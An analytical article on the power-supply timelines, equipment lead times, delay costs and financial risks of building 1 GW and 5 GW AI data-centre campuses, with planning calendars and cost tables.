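For example, a large combined-cycle plant needs its electrical connection about seven months before it opens. For a plant opening in December 2029, the step-up transformer must be ready by May 2029. It takes 33 months to arrive, so the developer had to order it by August 2026.

The calendars below use these durations:

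- 18 months to prepare an application for a major air permit and get it approved
- 24 months for a short gas pipeline, and four years for a new interstate one
- 33 months for a step-up transformer, and 30 months for other large transformers
- 18 months from the delivery of a large turbine to full power
- 24 months for an order of engines, plus six months after the last delivery
- five years for a grid connection

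The engine figure is longer than the 8 to 19 months in Caterpillar's West Virginia order because later buyers may wait longer. The figure for a short pipeline is an assumption, and a dispute like the one at Project Jupiter could easily make the pipeline take longer.

None of the calendars includes a margin for delay. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, estimates that an 18-month project has a roughly even chance of slipping by a year or more once grid queues are counted. This is a rule of thumb, but a cautious developer might add a margin of up to a year to each calendar.

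### A 1 GW campus needed in three years

Suppose a developer decides in December 2026 that it needs 1 GW by December 2029. It could follow one of three plans. The permanent gas plan is off-grid and uses large combined-cycle units. The solar plan is also off-grid and gets 90% of its energy from panels and batteries and the rest from engines. The third plan runs on engines for two years and then moves to the grid.

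| Last safe date to | Permanent gas | Solar, batteries and backup gas | Bridging power, then grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure land | June 2026 (passed) | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Start the air permit application | June 2026 (passed) | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| Order generators | Summer 2025 (passed) | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Order large transformers | August 2026 (passed) | December 2026 | December 2028 |
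| Contract for gas supply | April 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Apply to the grid | Not needed | Not needed | December 2026 |
| Start building the power plant | December 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 |

The deadline for ordering turbines for a permanent gas plant passed more than a year ago. The turbines would have to leave the factory by June 2028, and GE Vernova's chief executive said in March 2025 that he expected the company to be largely sold out through 2028 by the end of that summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*.

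The solar plan is still possible, but it allows only a year to assemble about 14,000 acres and get them approved. Land and permits can take two years, in which case the campus would open in late 2030. The developer can leave the batteries until about April 2028, but not the backup engines, because they have to power the whole campus after a few cloudy days.

Solar makes the air permit easier to get. If the engines supply 10% of the energy and use catalysts to meet the emission limit for large turbines, they would emit about 70 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A legal cap on their running hours could keep them below the 250-ton threshold for a major permit in an area with clean air. The calendar therefore allows 12 months for this permit instead of 18.

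A developer using bridging power has the most room for error. The developer must secure a site and apply for the air permit and grid connection now, but has another six months to order the engines. If a few engines arrived late, only part of the campus would be delayed. The engines will have to run longer if the grid connection is late, so it makes sense to get a permanent permit for them from the start.

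Some developers now choose to start on their own power and connect to the grid later. The chief development officer of Skybox, which builds campuses in Texas, told Troutman that he would rather use the grid but plans to take this approach with newer projects.

### A 5 GW campus needed in five years

A developer has two more years to build a 5 GW campus due in December 2031, but needs five times as much equipment. This calendar assumes that the large gas units finish over the course of a year and that one engine maker delivers 2 GW a year, the pace of the West Virginia order.

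| Last safe date to | Permanent gas | Solar, batteries and backup gas | Bridging power, then grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure land | April 2027 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Start the air permit application | June 2027 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Order generators | Mid-2026 (passed) | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Order large transformers | August 2027 | June 2027 | After the grid study |
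| Contract for gas supply | April 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Apply to the grid | Not needed | Not needed | December 2026 |
| Start building the power plant | December 2028 | June 2028 | June 2028 |

The gas plant's turbines would have to ship by June 2030, and GE Vernova expected that by now it would be mostly sold out through 2030. A developer might still find a few unsold delivery slots or combine orders from several makers, but the plan needs about eight large turbines, not counting spares.

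Engines no longer give the developer extra time. A maker delivering 2 GW a year needs 30 months to deliver 5 GW, so the first engines have to arrive in December 2028 and the developer has to order them now. Splitting the order equally between two makers would halve the delivery period and move the last safe order date to March 2028, if both had enough spare capacity.

Solar is hardest to scale up because it needs so much land. The campus would need about 70,000 acres, or 110 square miles, and the developer would have 18 months to assemble it. The backup engines would also emit about 340 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, enough to require a major permit. They would need a pipeline that can supply enough gas for the full 5 GW on a dark winter day, even though it would carry little gas for most of the year.

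A new interstate pipeline takes up to four years, so all three plans need a gas contract by the middle of 2027. The first units could run on gas from a short spur until the pipeline is finished.

At this size, a developer that uses engines as bridging power may wait many years for the grid to replace them. If the region first needs a long new transmission line, the grid might not be ready until about 2036. If the grid can deliver 5 GW after the usual five years, grid power arrives as the campus opens and the developer hardly needs the engines. The developer has to order the engines before the grid study shows which case applies.

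### Developers who already have turbines or a connection

Turbine slots for mid-2028 would bring the opening of the 1 GW gas plant forward by at least two years, from 2032 or 2033 to June 2030. The plant would still be six months late because of the air permit, which takes 18 months to get and must come before 24 months of construction. A developer with enough slots for the 5 GW plant could still meet the December 2031 date, since that plant's next deadlines are in April 2027.

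A site with 1 GW of usable grid capacity is worth more, because the developer would need only emergency generators and could wait until December 2027 to start constructing the buildings. Few old industrial sites have a connection that large.

An existing 1 GW connection would cover a fifth of the 5 GW campus's load, letting the first buildings open while work continued on the rest. It would also cut the engine order to 4 GW, which would move the last safe date for ordering engines from December 2026 to June 2027.

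### What a month of delay costs

SpaceX's rental contracts give a market price for AI computing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for access to about 325,000 chips, and Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's rate is about $5.30 per chip per hour and Google's is about $11.50, compared with the $2.40 that Newkirk and colleagues assumed for an H100. The contracts probably cover newer chips, so the difference doesn't mean that rents for the same chip have risen.

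Anthropic's chips make up part of two data centres that together provided about 1.0 GW of computing power when SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026. At that price, a gigawatt therefore rented for at least $1.25 billion a month. Thomas's estimate is a little lower, at $10–12 billion a year, or $0.8–1 billion a month.

However, a delayed developer does not always lose that much. The table gives three estimates for a 1 GW campus. They assume that the chips cost $17.6 billion and last five years, that the buildings cost $10 billion (Bye's estimate), and that the cost of capital is 8% a year.

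| What the delay leaves idle | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Finished buildings, with the chips ordered for later | $0.07 billion |
| Buildings and chips the developer already owns | $0.5 billion |
| Computing that a customer would have rented | $1.2 billion |

The middle figure is $0.29 billion of lost chip value plus $0.18 billion of interest. The last is the rent minus about $40 million for electricity the campus doesn't use. These are alternatives and can't be added together, because the rent pays for the chips.

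A developer that misses a date can also lose the whole contract. Google could end its deal with SpaceX, worth about $30 billion, if SpaceX did not give it access to the chips by 30 September 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

### The price of reserving equipment that is never used

One developer reportedly paid $25 million to reserve a turbine slot, according to Tom's Hardware. The table compares this payment and larger commitments with the cost of idle buildings and chips, which is $0.5 billion a month. It assumes a 1.2 GW plant, engines at $600 per kilowatt, a finished gas plant at $2,500 per kilowatt, and no resale value.

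| Unused purchase | Loss | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two turbine slots | $50 million | 3 days |
| A 15% deposit on engines | $108 million | 7 days |
| All the engines | $720 million | 6 weeks |
| A finished gas plant | $3 billion | 6 months |

Reserving is worthwhile if the chance of using the equipment is greater than

cost of reserving ÷ (months saved × cost of each month).

If two slots save two years, they are worth paying for even if the developer has just a 0.4% chance of using them. At the lowest cost of delay, $0.07 billion a month, a 3% chance is enough. A finished plant is worth building for a 25% chance of use if the developer has already bought the chips. If the developer can delay buying them, the plant costs more than the delay it would prevent.

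A developer can therefore rationally reserve far more turbines than it expects to use. When many developers do this, the queue gets longer for everyone, and manufacturers find it harder to tell how much demand is real. Larger deposits would discourage this, but if each month saved is worth $0.5 billion, even a $1 billion deposit would be worth paying to save two years, provided the developer had a better than 8% chance of using the turbines.

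### Who pays if demand falls

The loss falls first on whoever has promised to pay for equipment without a matching promise from a customer. Chevron was in that position for 17 months, and until it makes its final decision, it could cancel the plant and try to use the turbines elsewhere. Once the plant is running, much of the risk passes to Microsoft for 20 years, though it is not established what Microsoft would owe if it left early. Chevron is aiming for a return in the mid-teens percent, partly to compensate for the risks it keeps.

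SpaceX has less protection. It has agreed to buy turbines through 2029, but either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX is guaranteed only about $3.75 billion of rent at the full rate. If the contract ended, it could use the chips itself or find another customer. SpaceX also carries the legal risk. The Decoder reports that the company warned in its filing that injunctions or revoked permits could harm the AI business.

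Mobile turbines and many engines are easier to reuse than other equipment because a company can move them to another site. In a slump, though, anyone selling them would be competing with other owners, and prices would fall. An off-grid combined-cycle plant and a short pipeline built to supply it may be left with no customer.

When a utility builds the plant, households and other businesses may have to pay part of its cost. Meta's 15-year contract with Entergy covers only about half the likely life of the three plants in Louisiana. If Entergy recovers the plants' $3.2 billion cost evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will still be unpaid when the contract ends. Other customers would owe that money unless Meta renewed or someone else needed the power.

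This risk is larger in Georgia. In December 2025 the state's regulators let Georgia Power add almost 10 GW of generation by 2030. Data centres account for about 80% of the new demand. Three years earlier, the utility had forecast a need for 400 MW. Under a January 2025 rule, large customers must pay for the transmission and distribution capacity that serves them, but the regulators have since begun investigating whether the rule works. Foley & Lardner expects the investigation to finish by the end of 2026.

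Contractors can lose money even if demand holds up. The same firm warns that contracts written before the current backlog rarely specify who pays when a permit is late, so a crew that arrives on the promised date may have to wait at its own expense. It advises contractors to tie payments and start dates to a signed grid agreement or an approved permit instead of the customer's planned opening date.
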